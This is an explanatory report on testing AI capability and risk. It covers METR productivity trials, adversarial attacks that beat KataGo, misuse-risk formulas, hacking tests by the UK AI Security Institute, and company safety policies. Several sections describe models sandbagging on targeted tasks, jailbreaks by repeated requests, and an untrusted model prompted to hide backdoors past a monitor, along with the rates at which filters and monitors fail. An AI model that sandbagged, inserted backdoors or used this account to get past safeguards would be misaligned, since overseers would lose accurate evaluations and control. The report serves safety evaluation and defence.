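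The results fit the last sign fairly well, since Epoch's staff graded the work by hand against the rubric they use for people. That standard may be demanding, though. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every October output if an employee had submitted it, but employees' first drafts often need revision too. Similar faults also appeared in several models and in both rounds. Hong and colleagues' summary doesn't describe any runs with a different scaffold or after fine-tuning.

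The scores also differ too much between models to show a limit of AI in general. If the tasks stayed the same between October and November, Anthropic's newest model gained 17 points in one release while OpenAI's gained nothing. But Astra scored almost 19 points higher than Fable on the strict measure in Humanity's First Exam, so carelessness with simple questions is evidently not why it trails Fable at Epoch.

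Epoch has already removed the task of making basic charts from the suite, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try and now does part of this work for Epoch. Removing solved tasks makes sense for a list of work still to automate, but if Epoch keeps doing it, the suite's average will understate how much of Epoch's work models can do.

The agents inside OpenAI also perform unevenly, as the title of OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) suggests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). These results don't fit a simple division between checkable work and judgement, because engineers can measure how fast inference code runs and whether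 its output is right, which makes it easier to check than most work. The agents may have lacked knowledge of OpenAI's systems that tests don't provide.

### Does AI make programmers faster?

If models are strong at code and weak at judgement, a programmer who supplies the judgement might gain a lot from them. METR tested this in a 2025 randomized trial. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

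The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Before the trial they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. They knew their projects very well, which left less for a model to add, and they accepted fewer than half of its suggestions. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before.

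METR's study measured what skilled developers achieved with AI models in early 2025, and the slowdown it found did not last. METR let the developers use the tools as they liked, so the study did not test the models under strong elicitation. A specialist in AI coding tools might have got more out of the same models.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models probably do speed developers up considerably, but that the trial's design has become unreliable. In the follow-up study, developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero.

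The true savings were probably larger because some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't speed up the others. The true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, to avoid doing them by hand, the measured saving is only about 8%.

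Many developers also now run several agents at once. A developer might start three agents on three tasks that would each take an hour by hand, and all three might finish an hour later. A study that times each task separately would find no gain, even though the developer did three hours' work in one.

Without a reliable trial, people have turned to less direct evidence. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. The researchers presumably think the agents are worth it, but the developers in 2025 mistakenly thought AI was saving them time.

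METR has since tried to measure the output of a whole company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

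A doubling of speed would not show that models have good research judgement, because Anthropic's researchers can still choose the questions and discard the bad ideas while agents do the parts they are good at.

### How superhuman Go programs lost to simple tricks

The best-tested weakness is in programs that play the board game Go. The strongest programs have been far better than any human for years, yet amateurs have learned to beat them. The rules decide who won, so this weakness doesn't involve judgement that nobody can grade.

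KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and its search looks ahead from the most promising moves. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program only to beat it. When this attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker first trained against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it learned to win. Its training took at most about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

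Their first attack exploited the scoring by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker still had a few stones in KataGo's territory. Those stones counted under the computer rules in use, so KataGo lost. Go players objected that the stones were dead by human convention and that KataGo had won easily. In the terms used above, the failure didn't appear under a fair grader.

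Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions and trained a new attacker, which found a much more serious flaw. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds that ring from the outside. In Go, a player captures a group by filling the last empty point next to it, and KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though it otherwise played Go poorly.

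The trick is simple enough for people to use. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

Researchers have checked KataGo's failure for nearly all the signs of a real weakness. It recurs in almost every game. More search, the nearest thing in Go to longer reasoning, helps but doesn't eliminate it. KataGo still lost about 70% of the time when it examined ten million positions per move. The grading is also fair, because the rules of Go determine who wins.

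Further training also failed to remove the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three defences against newly trained attackers. KataGo's developers had already added positions from ring attacks to its training, but attackers won 91% of games against that version. The researchers also spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, and a new attacker still won 81% of games. Against a Go program they built around a different kind of neural network, attackers won 78%. Some of these defences did stop the attacks that were already known. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were new versions of the ring.

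KataGo still beats the best professionals when they play normally, because normal play hardly ever produces these rings. If KataGo lost one ordinary game in 100,000 because of a ring, fixing the flaw would raise its win rate by 0.001 percentage points. No rating list would detect that gain, and self-play training would have almost nothing to learn from. But an opponent who aims for a ring produces one in nearly every game.

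High average performance is therefore poor evidence of how a system will do against someone looking for its errors, even if the system trained with a perfect checker and an enormous number of practice games. Passing a test on known attacks is also poor evidence that a repair worked. The repaired programs in the 2024 study passed such tests and then lost to new attackers, so a tester has to search for weaknesses again after a repair. We don't know how much of this applies to language models, but Go should have been one of the easier places to build a robust system, because it has fixed rules and a clear result.

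### Will training close the gap?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended work. They still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Others expect training to close the gap.

The main argument for a lasting difference is that reinforcement learning needs many results that can be graded quickly and easily. Code and mathematics provide such results, but it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was the right choice, and that yields only one data point.

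Past progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI found that progress recently sped up on three measures of AI capability, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not have sped up in other kinds of work. Another benchmark, on which models can't use external tools, showed no speed-up. Developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on that setup, but the data from before reasoning models cover only about a year, so a speed-up could easily have gone unnoticed.

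Naam adds figures from inside AI companies. For the same models, the 80% time horizons implied by Epoch's capabilities index are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. The horizon on OpenAI's work also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short time to judge a trend, and both comparisons rest on converting an index into hours.

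People who expect the gap to close can point to how fast the examples change. In a year, METR's rating of the best evaluation designs rose from clearly below the bar to borderline above it. Epoch has automated a task that was recently part of its test. According to a broader analysis cited by Hall and Myers, AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. Hall and Myers's own results on choosing questions are less encouraging, so whether the gap is closing may depend on the field or on what the testers count as research taste. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further.

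Mollick (2026) makes a similar observation in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, based on using the model before its release. He still found important areas where it fell well behind people, but writes that these weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or made-up facts.

Developers can also make open-ended work easier to grade. Epoch's rubrics break the question "is this a good research plan?" into smaller ones, and a developer could train a model against thousands of such rubrics. The model might learn to satisfy the rubrics without doing better work. Using AI models as graders would make training cheaper, but if they rate their own output above better human work, as Hong found, they would reward worse work.

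Some of the disagreement comes from whether people measure the gap in task length or in calendar time. Suppose the length of tasks models can do doubles every 3.6 months for both checkable and open-ended work, but open-ended work lags by a year. The checkable tasks they can do will then always be about ten times as long (2 to the power of 12/3.6). If models could do 27-hour checkable tasks and 2.7-hour open-ended ones today, the gap would grow from about 24 hours now to about 240 hours in a year, even though the lag would still be one year.

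The two sides disagree only if one expects the delay to grow and the other expects it to stay the same or shrink. Measuring how the delay changes requires testing several generations of models on the same open-ended tasks and marking the results to the same standard. METR has so far published little more than a comparison with a year ago, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers on its November update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

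Checkability can't explain every remaining weakness either. KataGo had a perfect checker and still has its blind spot, and the picture questions that models get wrong have definite answers. Training that closed the gap in judgement might fix neither failure.

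## Which evidence should decide which safety question?

In November 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed none of Epoch's tasks to the standard Epoch expects of employees. In the same month, a pre-release version of Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 of its attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had spent five months building the network, called Zero Energy, as its hardest hacking test. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards.

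Which evidence is relevant depends on how the harm would come about. A company that wants Astra to do its research unsupervised should pay more attention to Epoch's result, while one that wants to keep hackers out should pay more attention to AISI's.

### Four questions to ask about a threat

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break the risk from misuse into four numbers: how many people attempt an attack, how often each of them tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write this as

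expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. They calculate it with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds.

Capability tests mostly inform P, but AI can also increase the number of attackers or how often each one tries. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In its tentative estimates, all four numbers contributed to the added risk and none dominated.

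Anyone who uses the formula still has to choose a value for P. It could be the best rate that an elicitor reached, the worst that a failure-finder saw, or something in between. Four questions help with that choice:

- How many attempts can someone make?
- Can they tell when an attempt has succeeded?
- What does a failed attempt cost?
- Who bears that cost?

Who bears the losses from an agent's failures affects whether anyone has a reason to stop running it. A hacker who loses $168 on a failed run can decide whether another is worth the money, but a company may keep a cheap, careless agent running for years if its customers bear the losses.

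### Three worked cases

Suppose a misuser wants a piece of malicious code, and a model writes a working version in 1% of attempts. If attempts are cheap and independent, and the misuser can test the code, 500 attempts will produce at least one success 99.3% of the time. The mathematician with a proof checker had the same odds. The expected loss is

loss from misuse = H × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

where p is the success rate per attempt, n is the number of attempts, and H is the harm if any of them succeeds.

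Here, preventing the misuser from telling which code works reduces the risk far more than making the model less capable. Halving the model's success rate to 0.5% lowers the misuser's chance of success only to 91.8%. If the rate stayed at 1% but the misuser couldn't tell which code worked, they would have to pick at random from 500 pieces, about five of which would work, and would succeed 1% of the time.

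Failed attempts can also carry a risk. If each failure has a chance d of getting the misuser caught, the chance of succeeding before that happens, with no limit on attempts, is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

With p at 1% and d at 10%, this comes to about 9%.

An agent that gets each step of a 20-step task right 95% of the time, and can't correct mistakes, completes the task 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Someone who gets only one attempt will fail nearly two times in three, but a misuser who can restart after each failure has an 89% chance of completing the task within five attempts. If a checker catches every wrong step and the agent can retry it once, the success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and the agent completes the task 95% of the time.

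The third case is a deployed system that makes one error in every 1,000 actions. In a million actions it will make about 1,000 errors, and

loss from errors = N × q × c

where N is the number of actions, q is the error rate, and c is the average cost of an error. Halving the error rate halves this loss. Pass@k is irrelevant, because customers have to live with every attempt and not just the best one.

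The misuse formula counts the harm only once, which suits cases like a leaked secret, where the first success does all the damage. If every success does new damage, as when a criminal robs one company after another, Anterola and colleagues' formula works better. At a 1% success rate, 500 attempts would lead to about five robberies.

### When attempts are not independent

Suppose a model can always break into 1% of company networks and never into the others. Then 500 attempts on one randomly chosen company have only a 1% chance of getting in, because the later attempts fail for the same reason as the earlier ones. A criminal willing to rob any company can try 500 different ones and has a 99.3% chance of getting into at least one.

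Steps in a long task can also depend on one another. For *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total as words came in. This required no planning or outside knowledge. If a model's accuracy per step stays constant at p, and one mistake ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

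H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model with 95% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 14 steps. At the same success rate, 99% accuracy allows about 69 steps and 99.9% allows about 693. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

But accuracy per step fell as the task went on. The best model in one experiment, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first step, but its accuracy on the whole task fell below 50% within 15 steps. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier steps, models made more mistakes on later ones. Multiplying first-step accuracy by itself for each step therefore overestimates how well these models do on long tasks. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go.

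*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that a constant rate of decay fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a certain length. Tests that stopped just short of that length would not have revealed the drop.

It is also hard to tell whether an agent becomes safer to leave unsupervised after the early part of a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) explained METR's data with a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time, but in 2026 Ord concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) replies that averages over many tasks can't show this. Suppose half the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at every step and the other half carry 10%. The average risk starts at 5.5%. After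 20 steps, most of the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, so the average has dropped to 2.2%, even though no task has become safer. An operator who relaxed supervision at that point would underestimate the risk on the harder tasks, which is still 10% per step. Running each task many times can help distinguish a fall in risk within tasks from a change in the mix of surviving tasks.

Whether a deployed system's errors are independent doesn't affect how many to expect, but it does affect whether they arrive gradually or all at once. If each of a million actions has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of error, there will nearly always be between 900 and 1,100 errors, spread out enough for staff to handle. If instead there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a faulty update spoils all million actions, the expected number is still 1,000, but the company will usually see no errors and occasionally see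 a million.

### Matching the evidence to the threat

| Situation | Number of attempts | Can they recognize success? | Cost of a failed attempt | Evidence that should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misuser wants code that is easy to test | Hundreds | Yes | A little computing, which the misuser pays for | Success over many attempts after strong elicitation, compared with what the misuser could do without the model |
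| An attacker targets a network with active defenders | Few | Yes | Possible discovery of the attacker | Success rate per attempt against defenders who respond |
| An assistant drafts work for an expert to review | Many | Usually | The expert's time | Average success on ordinary work, and how often the expert misses an error |
| An agent acts without review | Millions | Often only later | Damage, which customers may bear | Error rate under ordinary conditions, and the worst errors |
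| A filter blocks dangerous requests | As many as attackers can afford | Attackers usually can | Perhaps a banned account | Failure rate against attackers who adapt |

Evidence that suits one safety question can mislead someone who uses it to answer another. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, seven independent attempts would produce at least one success 92% of the time. But AISI notes that its simulated networks lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts, so a failed attempt used only computing. If each failure had a 50% chance of ending the attack, the attacker would succeed at most 46% of the time, however many attempts the budget allowed.

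Zero Energy is a harder test. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It is still a simulation, and Anterola and colleagues caution that results from such simulations don't directly estimate how often real attacks would succeed. They also found the public evidence on biological risk too thin to support any numerical limit.

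### When does elicitation put a limit on risk?

A developer can't try everything that users will try, but it might still hope to show that nobody is likely to do much better than its own testers did. Josh Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examines when developers can show this.

Clymer separates two dangers. The first is that people might get more out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most they could achieve. The second is that the model might behave more dangerously in use than in testing, because something in the new inputs brings out an ability it hadn't shown. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates how bad that could get.

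Red teaming uses testers as stand-ins for attackers, and capability elicitation uses a specially prompted or trained model as a stand-in for the model as it might behave after release. The result puts an upper limit on the risk only if the stand-in is at least as dangerous as what it represents. A test score can meet this condition even if it is only a lower bound on the model's true maximum, because the developer only needs to outdo the people who will have access to the model.

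To set an upper limit on what people might do with a model, testers need at least as much skill and labour as those people. Clymer gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they stand in for. Spending matters too, because AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on its ranges by up to 59%, and the operator needed no technical sophistication to do this. For its cyber time horizons, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare results over time. It acknowledges that this understates what models can do, so the figures are useful for following a trend but not as an upper limit.

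The model and its surroundings also have to stay fixed. Someone may publish a better scaffold, so the developer has to repeat the test as methods improve and be able to respond if the result gets worse. That works while the weights remain secure. Once the developer has published them, it can't withdraw them, and Clymer doubts that any test team could substitute for the entire machine-learning research community.

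Limiting what a model might do with unfamiliar inputs is harder. One approach is to prompt a version of the model that developers have trained to help with any request. The developers then have to list the ways the model might underperform, show that this training removed most of them, and argue that the rest are unlikely. The training would probably expose and remove a general reluctance to do harm, but it might miss sandbagging on a few important tasks. Clymer thought the models of the time were incapable of such targeted sandbagging, but developers have to check this again for every new model.

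The other approach is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. It depends on three conditions:

- If the model would underperform in the test, it also underperforms on the training examples.
- The training signal penalizes underperformance.
- Training then removes it.

Each of these can fail. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If one of the test tasks is secretly cooperating with another model, the model might hold back only on that task, and training on the first five wouldn't correct it. The training signal fails when human graders can't recognize the model's best work. Human demonstrations can also fail, because the best method for a model may differ from the best method for a person. Clymer notes that agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their score about eight times as often as people did. Even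 with a good signal, a few expensive demonstrations may not be enough to change the model's behaviour.

Developers can allow for imperfect elicitation by leaving a safety margin. If a model would be dangerous at a score of 80% and scores 30% after strong elicitation, testers could have missed a lot of its ability and still be right that it is below the danger threshold. If it scores 75%, they would need to be almost certain that they had missed very little.

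### "It fails on simple things, so it isn't dangerous"

The argument for this inference is reasonable. A serious attack takes many steps, and a model that makes mistakes on simple tasks will probably make one during the attack. If every step must succeed, the attack will fail if it includes even one step the model can't do.

The argument works when the attack depends on something the model does badly, no person or tool can do that part instead, and the attacker can't try again. Those conditions often don't hold. Many of the mistakes in Humanity's First Exam involve misreading pictures, and someone breaking into a computer network may never need to read one. Astra got about 2% of the exam's elementary questions wrong but still solved Zero Energy 12 times out of 12.

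Attackers can also choose their route. Anterola and colleagues give the example of getting into a network either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a flaw in its software. If the two routes are independent and have success rates a and b, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose a model succeeds at deception 5% of the time and at exploiting flaws 40% of the time. An attacker who tries both succeeds with at least one 43% of the time, so the model's weakness at deception hardly matters.

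A model's failure at the dangerous task itself is much better evidence, but it can quickly go out of date. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. According to Constantin, GPT-6 Astra then solved it in all 11 runs that finished.

### "It can do expert work, so we can trust it with that work"

Defenders of this inference can point out that employers already trust human experts who make mistakes. If an agent errs once in 1,000 actions and the person doing the job errs once in 500, handing over the work would halve the errors. Demanding perfection from the agent would then leave customers worse off.

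That comparison is good, but it relies on error rates, which a demonstration of expert work doesn't provide. Even 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% at the 95% confidence level. An employer can also infer more from a person's expertise than from a model's. Someone who can design a bridge can nearly always count the bolts in a photograph, but models' abilities are much more uneven.

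The severity of errors matters as well as their rate. If the agent's rare errors include deleting a database, while the person's are mostly misspelled names, the agent could make half as many errors and still do more damage. Rabanser and colleagues therefore base their safety score on the probability of breaking a rule multiplied by the expected severity of the violation.

They also argue that more autonomous agents should have to be more reliable. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. But if a person needs 30 seconds to check each action, checking a million takes more than 8,000 hours. A company that wants both safety and most of the savings needs an agent whose errors are rare, easy to undo, or concentrated in cases it can pick out for review.

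### The same improvement can make one risk smaller and another larger

Suppose an attacker uses a model to attempt a 20-step attack, and a company uses the same model for ordinary business tasks. The table shows what happens as the model becomes more reliable, assuming that steps are independent and that the attacker can restart freely but can't correct individual steps.

| Error rate per step | Attack succeeds in one attempt | Attack succeeds at least once in five attempts | Errors in a million business steps |
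|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 89% | 50,000 |
| 1% | 82% | 99.98% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 98% | Over 99.99% | 1,000 |

Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% prevents 40,000 errors for the company and more than doubles the chance that a single attack succeeds. At the 5% rate, the model's unreliability was a real obstacle for an attacker with one chance but a small one for an attacker with five.

A report of improved reliability is therefore mixed news for safety, and so is a report of persistent errors. A developer might accept the improvement and guard against misuse in other ways, since keeping a model careless would hurt ordinary users and barely slow down a patient attacker. Carelessness can even make misuse more harmful. An agent trying to steal files may destroy them by mistake, which can do more damage than the theft would have.

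### Safeguards, and models that check other models

An attacker succeeds when a filter against dangerous requests fails, so the filter's failure rate takes the place of p in the misuse formula. If a filter stops 99.9% of dangerous requests, an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once.

Penalizing failed attempts can help more than improving the filter. A filter with one-tenth the failure rate would still let this attacker through about 10% of the time. If the company kept the original filter but had a 10% chance of banning an account after each blocked request, an attacker with one account would get through only 1% of the time. The benefit depends on how hard it is to open new accounts. With 100 accounts, the attacker could again make about 1,000 requests, and the chance of getting through would return to 63%.

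One refusal is weak evidence about a safeguard that attackers can test repeatedly. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that repeating requests, with no other technique, produced a success rate of 100% or 50%, depending on how the researchers graded the answers.

Small tests can easily miss rare failures. Suppose users send a model a million different requests, 100 of which each have a 1% chance of getting a dangerous answer, while the rest are harmless. A test of 1,000 random requests has about a 10% chance of including any of the 100, and even if it does, the model will probably answer safely. Across all million requests, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63%.

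In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small tests. They measured the probability p that each request would produce a dangerous answer, instead of recording only whether one answer was dangerous. They then converted each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and used a regularity in the highest scores. If only one request in n has a score above ψ, then approximately

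ln(1/n) = aψ + b

The researchers estimated a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and extended the line to larger n. When they used 900 requests to forecast the probability for the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a test that records only "no failures seen" gives no such estimate. The method assumes that test requests resemble the ones users will send. The researchers studied attackers who don't adapt, so someone who learns from each refusal could do better than the forecast. The Go programs, for example, passed tests against known attacks and then lost to new ones.

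A second safeguard helps only to the extent that it catches attacks the first one misses. If a filter and a monitor each miss 1% of attacks, and their misses are independent, one attack in 10,000 will get past both. If the same disguises fool both, one in 100 will. Murray and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with written arguments that a system is safe. If ten claims are independent and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 90%, and independence is often a poor assumption.

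The same problem arises when developers use models to check other models. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* had a model answer repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead. With one right answer, one wrong answer and independent votes, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If each vote is right 95% of the time and k is 3, the wrong answer wins about once in 7,000 decisions. The method also discards badly formatted answers, because they may signal errors that several votes share. But voting confirms any mistake the model makes more than half the time, as it did on the checkers puzzle, so asking the same model again is a weak check on its consistent errors.

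False alarms matter too. Suppose a monitor checks a million actions, 1,000 of which are harmful. It catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Staff will receive 990 real alarms and almost 10,000 false ones, and may start to ignore all of them. The monitor's overall accuracy, 99%, doesn't show this problem, so a developer needs the miss rate, the false alarm rate and an estimate of how common harmful actions are.

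Testing a monitor properly requires both elicitation and failure-finding. In an experiment Clymer describes, testers prompted an untrusted model to hide backdoors in software while safeguards such as monitoring were in place, and the researchers estimated how many backdoors it might insert in real use. If the testers elicit only clumsy attacks from the model, the monitor will catch them easily, and its measured failure rate will be too low.

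## What do safety policies, laws and reporting standards ask for?

Most AI safety policies use elicitation to judge how dangerous a model is and failure-finding to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. The policies differ a lot in how much elicitation they require, and they rarely define how often a model must succeed to count as capable.

### How hard must developers try?

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission released a code of practice to help them comply. Companies that sign the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) agree to use "at least the state of the art" against severe risks, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule a risk out.

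According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code's appendix on elicitation requires signatories to minimize under-elicitation and deception by the model, for example with more computing time, better scaffolds or fine-tuning. Signatories' methods must match both what misusers could do and how they expect people to use the model. These two requirements can call for different tests.

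Unlike a fixed list of techniques, a "state of the art" standard gets stricter as methods improve. But evaluators can disagree about what it includes, especially when the best scaffolds are secret. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could start enforcing the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026, for example by requesting access to a model or recalling it.

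The companies' own policies are also voluntary, but lawmakers have drawn on them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act as examples.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) aims to estimate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". Testers use the model's highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that hardly ever refuses. They should also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds keep improving. If a model sandbags, testers must find a way to overcome this or assume a cautiously high score.

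In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee argues that developers should train a special version of each model for each dangerous task. According to the post, only OpenAI has committed to doing this, and there is limited evidence that it has followed through. Experiments with password-locked models support the proposal, since fine-tuning often recovered abilities that prompting missed.

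### How Anthropic's requirements became less specific

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, included two figures that outsiders could have checked. Testers were to use 1% of compute for elicitation and leave a sixfold buffer in scale between a tested model and a danger threshold. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind similarly planned tests for every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power.

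Anthropic dropped both figures in October 2024, saying that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation couldn't yet support a precise buffer. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) also admits that some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

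Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required researchers to show that they couldn't get sufficiently useful results from a model even with the resources of a realistic attacker. They had to test a version of the model without safety training and do at least basic fine-tuning. If they couldn't show that the model was safely below a threshold, Anthropic would treat it as having crossed that threshold.

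Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has no comparable elicitation requirement. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort into investigating (for example, via capability evaluations) the case for risk" and to publish its findings, with some redactions.

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
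|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation effort | Match a realistic attacker, with at least basic fine-tuning | "Significant effort", with no set method | Approximate everything the expected attacker could get |
| Safety margin | Allow for months of better elicitation, and assume danger if in doubt | Argue the case, with no set margin | Treat results as a lower bound |
| Robustness of safeguards | Show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to succeed consistently | Keep filters at least as robust as the first version, and keep attacking them | Set a measure and a required level for each safeguard |
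| Testing over time | Retest after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of better methods | Publish a risk report every three to six months | Watch for new elicitation methods and reassess as needed |

The newer policy is better in at least one respect, because each risk report has to cover all the models Anthropic has publicly deployed and explain how their abilities, the threats and the safeguards relate to each other. A company could meet a strict elicitation standard without explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable. But an outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic's effort was significant, whereas anyone with the records could have checked whether testers had fine-tuned the model.

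The consequences of test results are also less automatic than they once were. GovAI explains that under its original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put the required protections in place. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, though it remains free to pause at other times.

### What success rate counts as a capability?

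None of the three policies in the table sets a number of runs in its section on capability tests, and the thresholds seldom include a success rate. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said it could rule out dangerous abilities in AI research by showing that a model fell short of an easier checkpoint. A model would reach that checkpoint once it could complete a wide range of two- to eight-hour programming tasks without help.

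By METR's standard curve, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. So the model passes the checkpoint if a 50% success rate is enough, but if 80% is required, it doesn't reach even the easy end of the range. Two evaluators could accept the same data and still disagree about whether Anthropic needed to test for the full threshold.

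In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the lower of its two research thresholds. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Stating a success rate would not have removed the need for subjective judgement, but it would have clarified what people were judging.

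In Anthropic's early tests for autonomous replication, a model reached the warning level if it passed half of the tasks, and it passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time. Such a low rate makes sense for a threat in which a model can keep trying, but it would be a poor standard for deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised.

The policies do require sustained performance in one area, the automation of AI research. OpenAI's High threshold is an effect equal to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. No single brilliant result could show that. Anthropic's threshold for automated research in version 3.4 can be met in two ways:

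- Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost.
- AI capabilities advance at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research, and further acceleration looks likely.

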